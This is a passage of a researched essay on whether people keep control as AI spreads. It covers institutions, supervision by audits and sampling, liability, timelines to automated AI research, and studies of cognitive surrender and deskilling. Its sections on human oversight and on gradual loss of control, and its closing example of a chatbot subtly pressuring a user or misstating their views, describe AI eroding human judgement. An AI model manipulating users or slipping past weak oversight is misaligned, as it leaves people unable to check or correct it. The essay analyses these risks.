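The combination of poverty, shame and empty days was clearly very bad for people in Marienthal. Extra money does not seem to make most people idle while they still have a job. Having demands on their time seems, by itself, to help people somewhat, though the evidence for this, from the women of Marienthal and the civil servants' memory scores, is weaker.

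None of these groups lived in a society where nobody needed to work. Lottery winners could spend their money because other people were baking bread and driving buses. A bored pensioner can volunteer at a school that is short of staff, but a school run by AI might have nothing for volunteers to do. Working neighbours also affect how people without jobs feel. If nobody had a job, unemployment might carry no shame, which would make life easier than it was in Marienthal. But children would also grow up without seeing adults do anything that others depended on, and these studies can't show how that would affect them.

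### Free time and power

If the optimists about leisure are right, Ruth may have a very good life. She has friends, her pottery and enough money, and Keynes would probably admire how she spends her day. But she is still an idler. Keynes and Bostrom answer the fear that such a life would be miserable or empty, but don't explain what she could do if the government closed the pottery studio or halved her payments.

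Astral Codex Ten offers the stereotypical British aristocrat, who reads the paper, walks the dog and plays cricket, as proof that a life of leisure can be pleasant. But the aristocrat's leisure came from land he owned, and his class dominated Parliament. Citizens living on a state payment could have the same leisure without the land or the political influence. Amodei worries that democracy could fail if the economy no longer depended on ordinary citizens.

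Some of Amodei's own suggestions would give people little protection. He wonders whether a future economy of AI systems might distribute resources to people according to what the systems judged worth rewarding, based ultimately on human values. He says all such schemes have many possible problems. In this one, people might have to study what the systems rewarded, like the slave who studies his master's moods, and would have good reason not to complain about it.

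Danaher gives up more human control than he needs to. He lists among the main threats of automation the danger that people will become "moral patients", who receive benefits but no longer bring about change. But in his world of games, people would largely leave science and the work of reducing inequality and suffering to machines. Players could make many choices that mattered inside the game, but the machines' decisions would affect everyone outside it. Someone would still have to decide how much money each player received and who could join which game.

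People could use their free time for politics. A carer with 280 extra hours a year could attend council meetings, and an AI adviser could explain the budget to her. But the unemployed villagers of Marienthal had far more free time than that and still left their political parties, though hunger may explain much of this. The more serious difficulty is that Ruth already sits on a planning committee and her being there makes no difference.

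*What will remain for people to do* suggests that some work might stay with people even if AI were better at all of it, partly because people want a human to make certain moral judgements. If a country insisted on human judges and juries, they would keep real power over others' lives. A professional judiciary would give that power to a few thousand people and leave everyone else as idle as before. Juries would spread it much more widely, provided that jurors did more than approve the verdict an AI recommended.

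## The view that people and institutions will keep control

Some writers think that institutions protect most important decisions from being handed over to AI. A jury that wanted to leave its verdict to a machine, for example, would first have to get past judges, lawyers, an appeal court and a parliament. In their view, the worry about idlers and cattle confuses what AI can do with what people will let it do. The best-known case for this view is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they expect its largest effects to take decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is minor.

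They present this as a description of AI, a prediction and a recommendation, so the prediction depends partly on people following the recommendation. Narayanan made the same point in a 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He called a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", however well the AI behaves. He said avoiding it would take policy and politics, and he did not think success was guaranteed.

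### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages, which are the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, the adoption of those products by people and firms, and adaptation, in which organisations rearrange their work around the technology. Adaptation takes longest. When electricity arrived, factory owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with electric power. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

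Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are costly. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Firms also rely on much knowledge that nobody has written down.

Unreliable systems slow adoption further. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always manage seven kinds of task out of ten, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them. In the first case a firm could hand over those seven kinds, but in the second someone would have to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. He reported that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

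Anecdotes from late 2026 fit this picture. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that only about half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, have adopted AI, and that they spend little on it. He also quotes the head of the freight company Flexport, who heard from a large European logistics firm that German works councils, which represent employees, prevented it from using AI. If that is accurate, the councils used their legal rights to block AI, and a better model would not remove those rights.

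### Work as supervision

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does so. Factory workers went through a similar change when they stopped making things by hand and began monitoring assembly lines and programming robots. Narayanan compares the future office worker to a crane operator, who decides where the load goes but doesn't lift it. In software, he estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. Engineers still have to find out what customers need, and understand the finished program well enough to take responsibility for it.

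Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI through audits, monitoring that alerts someone when a system behaves oddly, automatic cut-offs, and designs that let people undo what the AI has done. They do not want a person to approve every AI decision, because they think that person usually ends up approving decisions without checking them, or that a less careful competitor skips the step and wins.

Suppose an insurer's AI decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong. If staff check 100 claims at random, they find about one of the day's 100 errors, at a hundredth of the cost of a full review. After a month they have found about 30, enough to estimate the error rate and perhaps see a pattern. Sampling can therefore be affordable when a full review isn't. But it gives people control over the system rather than over each decision, and the 99 or so customers a day whose errors it misses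 still need someone to appeal to. An audit might show that Paul's housing system refuses too many moves, but that wouldn't by itself get Paul his move to the coast.

Human supervision is also useful only if the supervisors' judgment is worth following. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people get their power from their tools, so AI alone should be compared with people using AI. They accept that chess is an exception, but they think few important tasks are like it. For example, chance limits how well anyone can forecast elections, and they predict that AI will not do much better at this than trained teams of people.

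Even if they are right, an employer may replace a team of ten with an AI that forecasts no better, because it costs a hundredth as much.

### The restatement of November 2026

AI had advanced a long way by November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, which the 2025 essay had expected to happen gradually. They still think that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI affects society.

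They are cautious partly because they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

Kapoor and colleagues do not want to keep every obstacle. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. The researchers ask how regulators could make trials faster, a question that defenders of the status quo tend not to ask. They value institutions as a source of stability but say that institutions need serious reform. Such reform is a problem for anyone who relies on slow institutions to keep people in charge, because a change that lets a hospital use AI sooner may also remove the committee that would have questioned it.

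In a 2025 essay, Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They borrow a definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm, and recommend protecting the free press and whistleblowers, building technical expertise in government, and preventing a few companies from gathering too much power. Most of the experts who answered a 2026 survey wanted something similar, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure*. A benefits office would be resilient in this sense if its staff could still pay people when the AI failed, which would mean paying for staff who are rarely needed.

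### Someone to answer for decisions

Another argument for continued human control rests on accountability, and it applies however good AI is. When a decision goes wrong, people want someone to compensate them, explain what happened and perhaps lose a job over it. Nobody can usefully punish a program. Courts therefore look for a responsible person or company, insurers want to know whose conduct they are covering, voters want someone to dismiss, and professional bodies want a member they can strike off.

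In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot misinformed the passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, so airlines have a reason to monitor their chatbots.

Liability doesn't give companies a reason to put a person in charge of each answer. Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told a passenger, although no employee had decided on the answer. A company might accept such bills if the chatbot saved more than it lost. If unsupervised AI caused fewer expensive accidents than AI with a human supervisor, insurers could even charge more when a company used a supervisor.

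Firms may also keep a person mainly to take the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, who had not been watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was supposed to monitor the car and occasionally take over, a job that people do badly when they have to do it for long periods.

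Voters and professions can do more than courts and insurers to keep people in control, because they can demand a human decision for its own sake. A parliament can require a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine would be fairer, and a medical board can forbid doctors to sign anything they have not examined. Doctors who defend such a rule are also protecting their incomes, which makes them determined allies but may make patients suspicious of them.

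### Competitors, narrow tools and slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the argument from competition by saying that companies have long competed by cutting safety, and that governments know how to stop them. American steamboat, meatpacking and mining companies did so until rules made them pay for the harm they caused. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise took more risks than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

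Waymo's success shows that regulators can decide which machines people get, but its cars still have no human driver. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a case that went worse, in which TikTok put pressure on other social media companies to let algorithms choose more of what users saw. Regulators acted slowly, partly because it is hard to trace harm to a particular product. A gradual loss of human judgement looks more like the social media case than like a car crash. If the members of Ruth's planning committee stop reading the designs, for example, there is no injury or accident to investigate.

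A participant in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says that chief executives could lose control of decisions without one all-purpose AI, by deferring to many narrow tools that are each good at one part of strategy. Every tool might pass its audit even if the executive decided almost nothing.

The faster adoption of generative AI is a weaker objection than it first appears. About 40% of American adults took it up within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that computers were expensive, and that trying a chatbot once is different from using it all day. Trying a chatbot is also different from letting it run a department.

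But slow change would not make people safe. The blogger oliviahelens accepts in *AI is not normal technology* that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. People could still lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if it took thirty years. Time helps only if people use it to object or to set limits. By December 2026 many people in the field were saying they opposed handing the future to AI. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #197* that opposing a handover is not a plan for preventing one, and that strong forces would push towards it.

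### The forecasts of November 2026

Institutions may have less time than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much shorter timeline in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

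Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

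In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. The host reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Both agreed that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan.

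Around the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts, and its model put superintelligence at about 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly moved. Forecasts that change this much within a year could lengthen again. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they should lengthen. He says that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

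In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. An AI that became a superhuman researcher in a laboratory would not be in charge of a hospital, and a works council would still have its legal rights. But the council might have one year instead of twenty to learn about the technology, and each month of delay would cost its employer more. The new forecasts therefore do little to refute the claim that institutions can keep control, but they make it much riskier to assume that institutions will adapt in time.

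### What would count for each side

Both sides expect many people to have jobs supervising AI, so counting those jobs would do little to show which side is right. The observations below would be better evidence.

| What to look at | Evidence that people are keeping control | Evidence that they are losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | They catch errors and change decisions | They approve almost everything, errors included |
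| Competition | Firms that drop oversight lose licences or customers | Those firms grow, and rivals copy them |
| Courts and insurers | They demand someone who understood the decision | They are satisfied if the company pays |
| Pace | Better AI changes organisations over decades | Firms reorganise around each new system within a year or two |
| Withdrawal | Organisations stop using a system and carry on | They find that they cannot work without it |

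If people rarely overrule an AI, it could be because the AI is excellent or because nobody is checking its work. An organisation could find out which by planting a few mistakes. For example, it could give Ruth's committee a plan for a footbridge too narrow for a wheelchair, to see whether the members still read the plans.

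## Does relying on AI weaken independent thinking?

Psychologists have planted mistakes in an AI's answers to see whether people notice them. Other researchers have let people work with an AI, then taken it away and tested how well they managed alone. These experiments measure different things, because a student may accept a wrong answer out of laziness and still be able to work out the right one, and an accountant who has forgotten long division may still spot a wrong total. Many of the experiments lasted less than an hour, while the concern is about the effects of relying on AI for decades.

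### Accepting wrong answers

The term "cognitive surrender" comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). In its three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

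Most participants could choose to consult OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short, confident explanation. The results therefore show only how people respond to GPT-4o's mistakes, not how often it normally makes them.

The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory. The third had 450 participants online and also tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful.

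| Share of puzzles people solved | Without AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Third experiment, no rewards | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong (Shaw and Nave report 15 in their summary). People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it. Chatbot users who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

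Using the chatbot was still reasonable. Although it was wrong about half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than those who worked alone. If they had used it the same way, they would have done as well as those working alone even with a chatbot that was right only 36% of the time. But they had trouble telling good advice from bad. Those who opened the chat followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

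Press accounts say people followed the chatbot's wrong answers either 80% or 73% of the time, and both figures are correct. The 80% comes from the first experiment alone, as Shaw told the news site PsyPost (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*). The 73% combines all three experiments, including the one with rewards. Both figures count only the puzzles for which people opened the chat, which they did about half the time. Across all the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer ready, people in the first experiment followed it about 42% of the time.

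Even that figure overstates its influence, because the planted mistakes were the ones people tend to make anyway. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents would count as having surrendered if they asked the chatbot and heard the same answer. Shaw and Nave also couldn't see whether people thought about an answer before accepting it. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm than either headline figure.

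In the second experiment, half of the participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time. Rewards and feedback made more difference in the third experiment, where some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But they also did much better without AI, so wrong advice still lowered their scores by about 19 points. Shaw and Nave didn't test the money and the feedback separately, and few decisions in ordinary life come with such quick feedback.

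These results also give a rough value for *q*, the share of an AI's errors that a human reviewer catches, which is a key number in the argument from competition. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot corrected its wrong answers about 20% of the time. If a firm's reviewers did no better, a $20 check on a $1,000 decision would pay for itself only if the AI was wrong more than 10% of the time. With rewards and feedback, *q* rose to 37%, which would lower that threshold to about 5%. Professional reviewers know their subject and may do better than participants solving puzzles, but they also have to stay alert all day.

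### Saying "I don't know"

An independent thinker also needs to recognise when they don't know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details rarely discussed online, so their chatbot, which used the model Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

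In the first of five experiments, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. When the researchers repeated this with wrong answers they had prepared in advance, the figures were 44% without the chatbot and 3% with it. In another experiment, people with the chatbot answered correctly 10% of the time, compared with 28% for people without it, but their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30.

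People consulted the chatbot slightly less and gave more correct answers when they earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment that reminded them of the stakes before every question, those with the chatbot declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, while those without it declined 41% of the time. The researchers had expected the chatbot to weaken the effect of the money, but found no sign of this.

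In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether people wanted it or not, as summaries now do in many search engines. When no money was at stake, people who saw the advice answered "I don't know" only 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw no advice.

Film trivia is a hard test of judgement, because someone who has forgotten a detail of a film, such as a uniform, has no way to check the chatbot's answer and some reason to think it might know. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models were right more often on most of the questions, though all three they tried failed on the hardest. People who trusted those models would therefore have been right more often, but they might still have lost the habit of asking whether they knew enough to answer.

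### Doctors and automation bias

Doctors have more training than these participants and more reason to be careful, but wrong advice misleads them too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that doctors reading scans were much less accurate when an AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. This is a typical case of automation bias. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even though they had training in how AI works. Sánchez considers this evidence weaker than the evidence of benefit, because it comes from single studies or from designs with known weaknesses.

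Relying on AI can have large benefits. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those who worked in the usual way. A hospital that kept AI out of its screening unit to protect its doctors' judgement would miss some of those cancers.

Doctors can also trust an AI too little. In a trial using written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors would have done better if they had simply used GPT-4's answers. People evidently don't accept everything a machine tells them, and a doctor with a firm opinion may be harder to persuade than someone who has no idea of the answer.

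### When the AI is taken away

A person can accept a wrong answer without their own abilities having got worse. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether working with an AI weakens those abilities. They let some people use OpenAI's GPT-5 and then removed it without warning, while a comparison group worked alone throughout. The researchers had given the AI the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get one. Both groups were then given the same three questions to do without help, and could skip any of them.

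| Experiment | People in the analysis | Solved: had used AI | Solved: worked alone | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the comparison group, presumably including many of its weakest. The researchers noticed the problem and tested everyone before the second experiment began. They also gave the comparison group a panel of worked examples that disappeared when the AI did, in case the sudden change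 on the screen had put people off. In this experiment the gap in correct answers was 6 points, down from 17, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Those who had ignored the AI did best, at 89%. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who ignored it may simply have been more determined.

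The reading experiment used practice questions for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Participants answered five questions with or without the AI and then three alone. The 13-point gap is some evidence that the effect is not limited to fractions, although the group was small.

In all three experiments, people were paid the same however well they did, and the sessions lasted about 15 minutes. Some participants may have lost interest rather than ability when they no longer had AI help. The people who worked alone had also just had more practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make ordinary effort feel slower and harder, which would make people want more help next time. This explanation would fit the argument about convenience, but they did not test it and don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

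The best-known experiment in schools ran for longer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) covers nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school, and a scientific journal published the results in 2025. The pupils came from about fifty classrooms and had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A second used a tutoring version that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on material from their teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only the usual resources, such as textbooks.

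Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group but did 17% worse on a later test without it. Those with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as the textbook group (KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*). The tutoring version's hints prevented the harm, but the extra success in practice produced no extra learning. A teacher judging only by practice work would have thought both chatbots were working very well.

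These people may not have lost anything they already knew. The Turkish pupils were learning new topics, and those who copied answers probably missed the practice they needed. This differs from an experienced surgeon forgetting a skill, because the pupils may not have learned it yet.

### Doctors after months of AI

The most alarming evidence about skilled professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. In 2025 a Polish team led by Krzysztof Budzyń compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. According to Sánchez, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the change and 22.4% after it.

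That is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about 21% of the original rate. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the loss as about 6%, which makes it sound much smaller than it was. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* gives a different figure for the later rate, 22.1%.

Sánchez treats the Polish result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of lost skill, because a comparison of two periods can mislead. If the patients examined without AI in the second period were healthier, or the doctors were busier, the rate would have fallen even with no change in anyone's skill.

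A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, while and after they used AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 32% to 40% with AI, then fell to 36% afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, the share was almost the same before and after the period with AI. The six experienced doctors stayed at 27% or 28% throughout. The researchers had hoped that the doctors would learn from the AI and keep the improvement, but found no clear sign of that either.

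Pedersen and colleagues studied so few doctors that they could have missed a moderate loss of skill. Their margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period. AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

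Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained in the usual way. The study used existing records and covered only six doctors, so the better group may have been more talented. The colonoscopy studies make deskilling a reasonable concern, but they don't show that using AI for a few months usually makes trained doctors worse at detection.

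### Programmers and maths students

In a January 2026 experiment on how AI affects professionals who are learning something new, Anthropic had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) in the programming language Python. *Learning Impacts*, an online summary of research, reports that those with AI help scored 50% on a test of understanding, and those without it scored 67%. The AI group's score was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms. Press and online accounts can confuse these two measures, as with the colonoscopies.

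The experiment is too small to give a precise figure, and it provides little evidence about skills the developers already had. But it matters for the claim that people will keep control by supervising AI, because programmers who check code must keep learning new libraries.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used years of records from ALEKS, an online maths program that millions of American students use. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that require reading and adjusting a graph on the screen. If students had simply become faster or lazier, their times on both kinds of problem should have changed.

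Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the gap between the time students spent on word problems and on graph problems had been fairly stable. Over the next eleven quarters, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In a separate college placement test, time on word problems also fell when students worked unsupervised, but not when someone was watching.

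The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if students had previously got 60% of such questions right, they would now get about 53%. The margin of error is wide, from 46% to just under 60%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were getting the answers from a chatbot.

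Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI, and the students whose practice times they measured were not the ones who took the placement tests, so they can't show that any particular student copied answers and then failed. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. Still, results got worse under supervision and better without it on just the problems that are easiest to paste into a chatbot, and it is hard to think of an explanation other than AI use. This is the best evidence so far that AI use outside experiments has left many students knowing less of what they practised.

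### Brain recordings and surveys

A much weaker study has received far more attention. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab recorded the electrical brain activity of about 55 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help. *Learning Impacts* reports that the ChatGPT users had the lowest brain engagement and weaker connections between regions involved in memory and planning. Afterwards, 83% of the ChatGPT users could not quote from their own essays, compared with 11% of the others.

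The study supports the claim that people put less thought into an essay when ChatGPT helps them write it. People who write less of an essay will naturally remember less of it, and their brains will be less active while they do less work. But a recording of brain activity made while someone uses ChatGPT doesn't show how well they can think without it. The study can't show that people's brains had changed permanently or that they had become worse at thinking about other things.

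Surveys have a different weakness. Michael Gerlich reported in 2025 that people who used AI more often tended to score lower on critical thinking, and that younger people depended on it most. Office workers and other professionals surveyed by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues that year said they put less effort into thinking when they used AI. Liu and colleagues point out that such evidence is largely correlational. AI may weaken people's thinking, or people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more.

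Shaw and Nave's first experiment offers some support for the second explanation. Participants who said they enjoyed demanding thought used the chatbot less, and fifteen minutes with a chatbot was too short to have caused the others' dislike of it. Both explanations could be true. Lee's survey also relies on people's own reports of their effort, and someone who works quickly with a good tool may feel that they are thinking less even if they are thinking about more important things.

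### Where AI has helped people learn

Some experiments have found that using AI makes people better at working without it. The fullest account is a November 2026 review by a Stanford team (Walker, Fesler and colleagues). It draws on 1,686 papers about AI in education, of which only 52 met the reviewers' standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Most of the others describe how people use AI or lack a good enough comparison group. A language model did part of the sorting, so the reviewers may have missed some good studies.

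The largest clear gain for schoolchildren who used AI themselves came from a trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons with pupils in grades 7 and 8. The pupils worked in pairs towards goals the teacher had set, and the class discussed the results. Using Gemini this way raised maths scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most.

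In an American experiment, 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject and wrote an essay about it, using either AI or traditional sources. Those who used AI knew more about the subject immediately afterwards and a week later. Their gains lasted better if they had asked the AI for explanations rather than drafts. But as in the fractions experiment, the students chose how to use the AI, so this difference may have had other causes.

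One small trial came closer to measuring independent thought. Ninety Taiwanese tenth-graders did science inquiries with ChatGPT's study mode, with feedback from classmates, or with neither. Those who used study mode scored highest on argument and critical thinking. If the result holds up elsewhere, it would be evidence against the view that talking to a machine must make people passive.

Other trials found no benefit. In a trial of 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8, those given an AI tutor worked more slowly and learned no more overall than the rest. In a study of 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England, those who took notes on a text understood and remembered more than those who only discussed it with a chatbot. The pupils nevertheless preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more, so people who judge a tool by how helpful it seems may choose the one that teaches them less.

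The difference between hints and answers is less clear than the Turkish experiment suggests. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. A student who reads a good explanation may learn more than one who guesses from hints, and both will probably learn more than one who copies the answer without reading it. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce their work, but that neither use has a consistent effect.

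Teachers' reliance on AI can also affect pupils who don't use it themselves. In a Turkish trial with 193 teachers, those with a chatbot used it mainly to produce teaching materials, which they barely edited. Their pupils became less motivated, and exam scores fell among the pupils of weaker teachers.

Supporters of AI in schools have unreliable evidence too. *The 50 percent problem* (buildcognitiveresonance), a blog post about education research, reports that a journal retracted a prominent analysis claiming huge learning gains from AI, but only after 400,000 views. The first edition of the Stanford review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found only 20 strong studies, none of them on American schoolchildren's own use of AI. Many tested adults, sometimes in a single 20-minute session. The November edition added five studies of American schoolchildren,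 but still included none that could show whether gains or losses last for years.

### From one task to a lifetime

The evidence is strongest for single tasks. People often accept wrong answers from an AI, feel more confident when they do, and learn less from a task if the AI does it for them. These effects are large enough to matter, but they depend on how people use the AI and what they stand to lose.

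The evidence on effects over months and years is stronger for learners than for people who already have a skill. Students who let AI do their practice probably learn less, as the Turkish experiment and the ALEKS records suggest. Among trained professionals, one study found a substantial loss of skill and another found none. Good tutoring with AI can improve learning over similar periods, so using AI does not inevitably cause these losses.

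No one yet knows how a lifetime of using AI would affect independent thinking. ChatGPT is four years old, and nobody has had such a tool always at hand from their first lessons through to a career. Small losses might add up, as Liu and colleagues fear, or they might level off once people have given up the skills they no longer need. People might also relearn a skill quickly when they need it.

The experiments also measure only part of independent thinking. A woman who can no longer add fractions may still decide for herself whom to trust, what she owes her parents and how to vote. The film questions come closest to testing that kind of independence, because people had to judge whether they knew enough to answer. Most stopped doing this within a few minutes of getting a chatbot, but the researchers did not check whether they started again after it was taken away.

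## Do people let AI judge, choose and form opinions for them?

In most experiments on whether people accept wrong answers from AI, researchers chose the questions and knew the right answers. In ordinary life people choose what to ask, and some ask a chatbot whether a husband is selfish, whether to leave a job or what to say to an angry daughter. Researchers can't simply mark the replies to such questions right or wrong, so they have to find out whether people are still acting on their own judgement.

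### Beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of this question, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues analysed 1.5 million of users' conversations with the chatbot Claude from December 2025. They looked for signs of situational disempowerment in users' beliefs, value judgements and actions.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead this person to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might get the facts right but pressure the person, without their noticing, into putting economic needs before nature. Or the person might know the facts and care about the forest but be too busy to write to the authorities, and the AI might draft a public comment that misstates their position. An AI could also turn a supporter of the development into an opponent.

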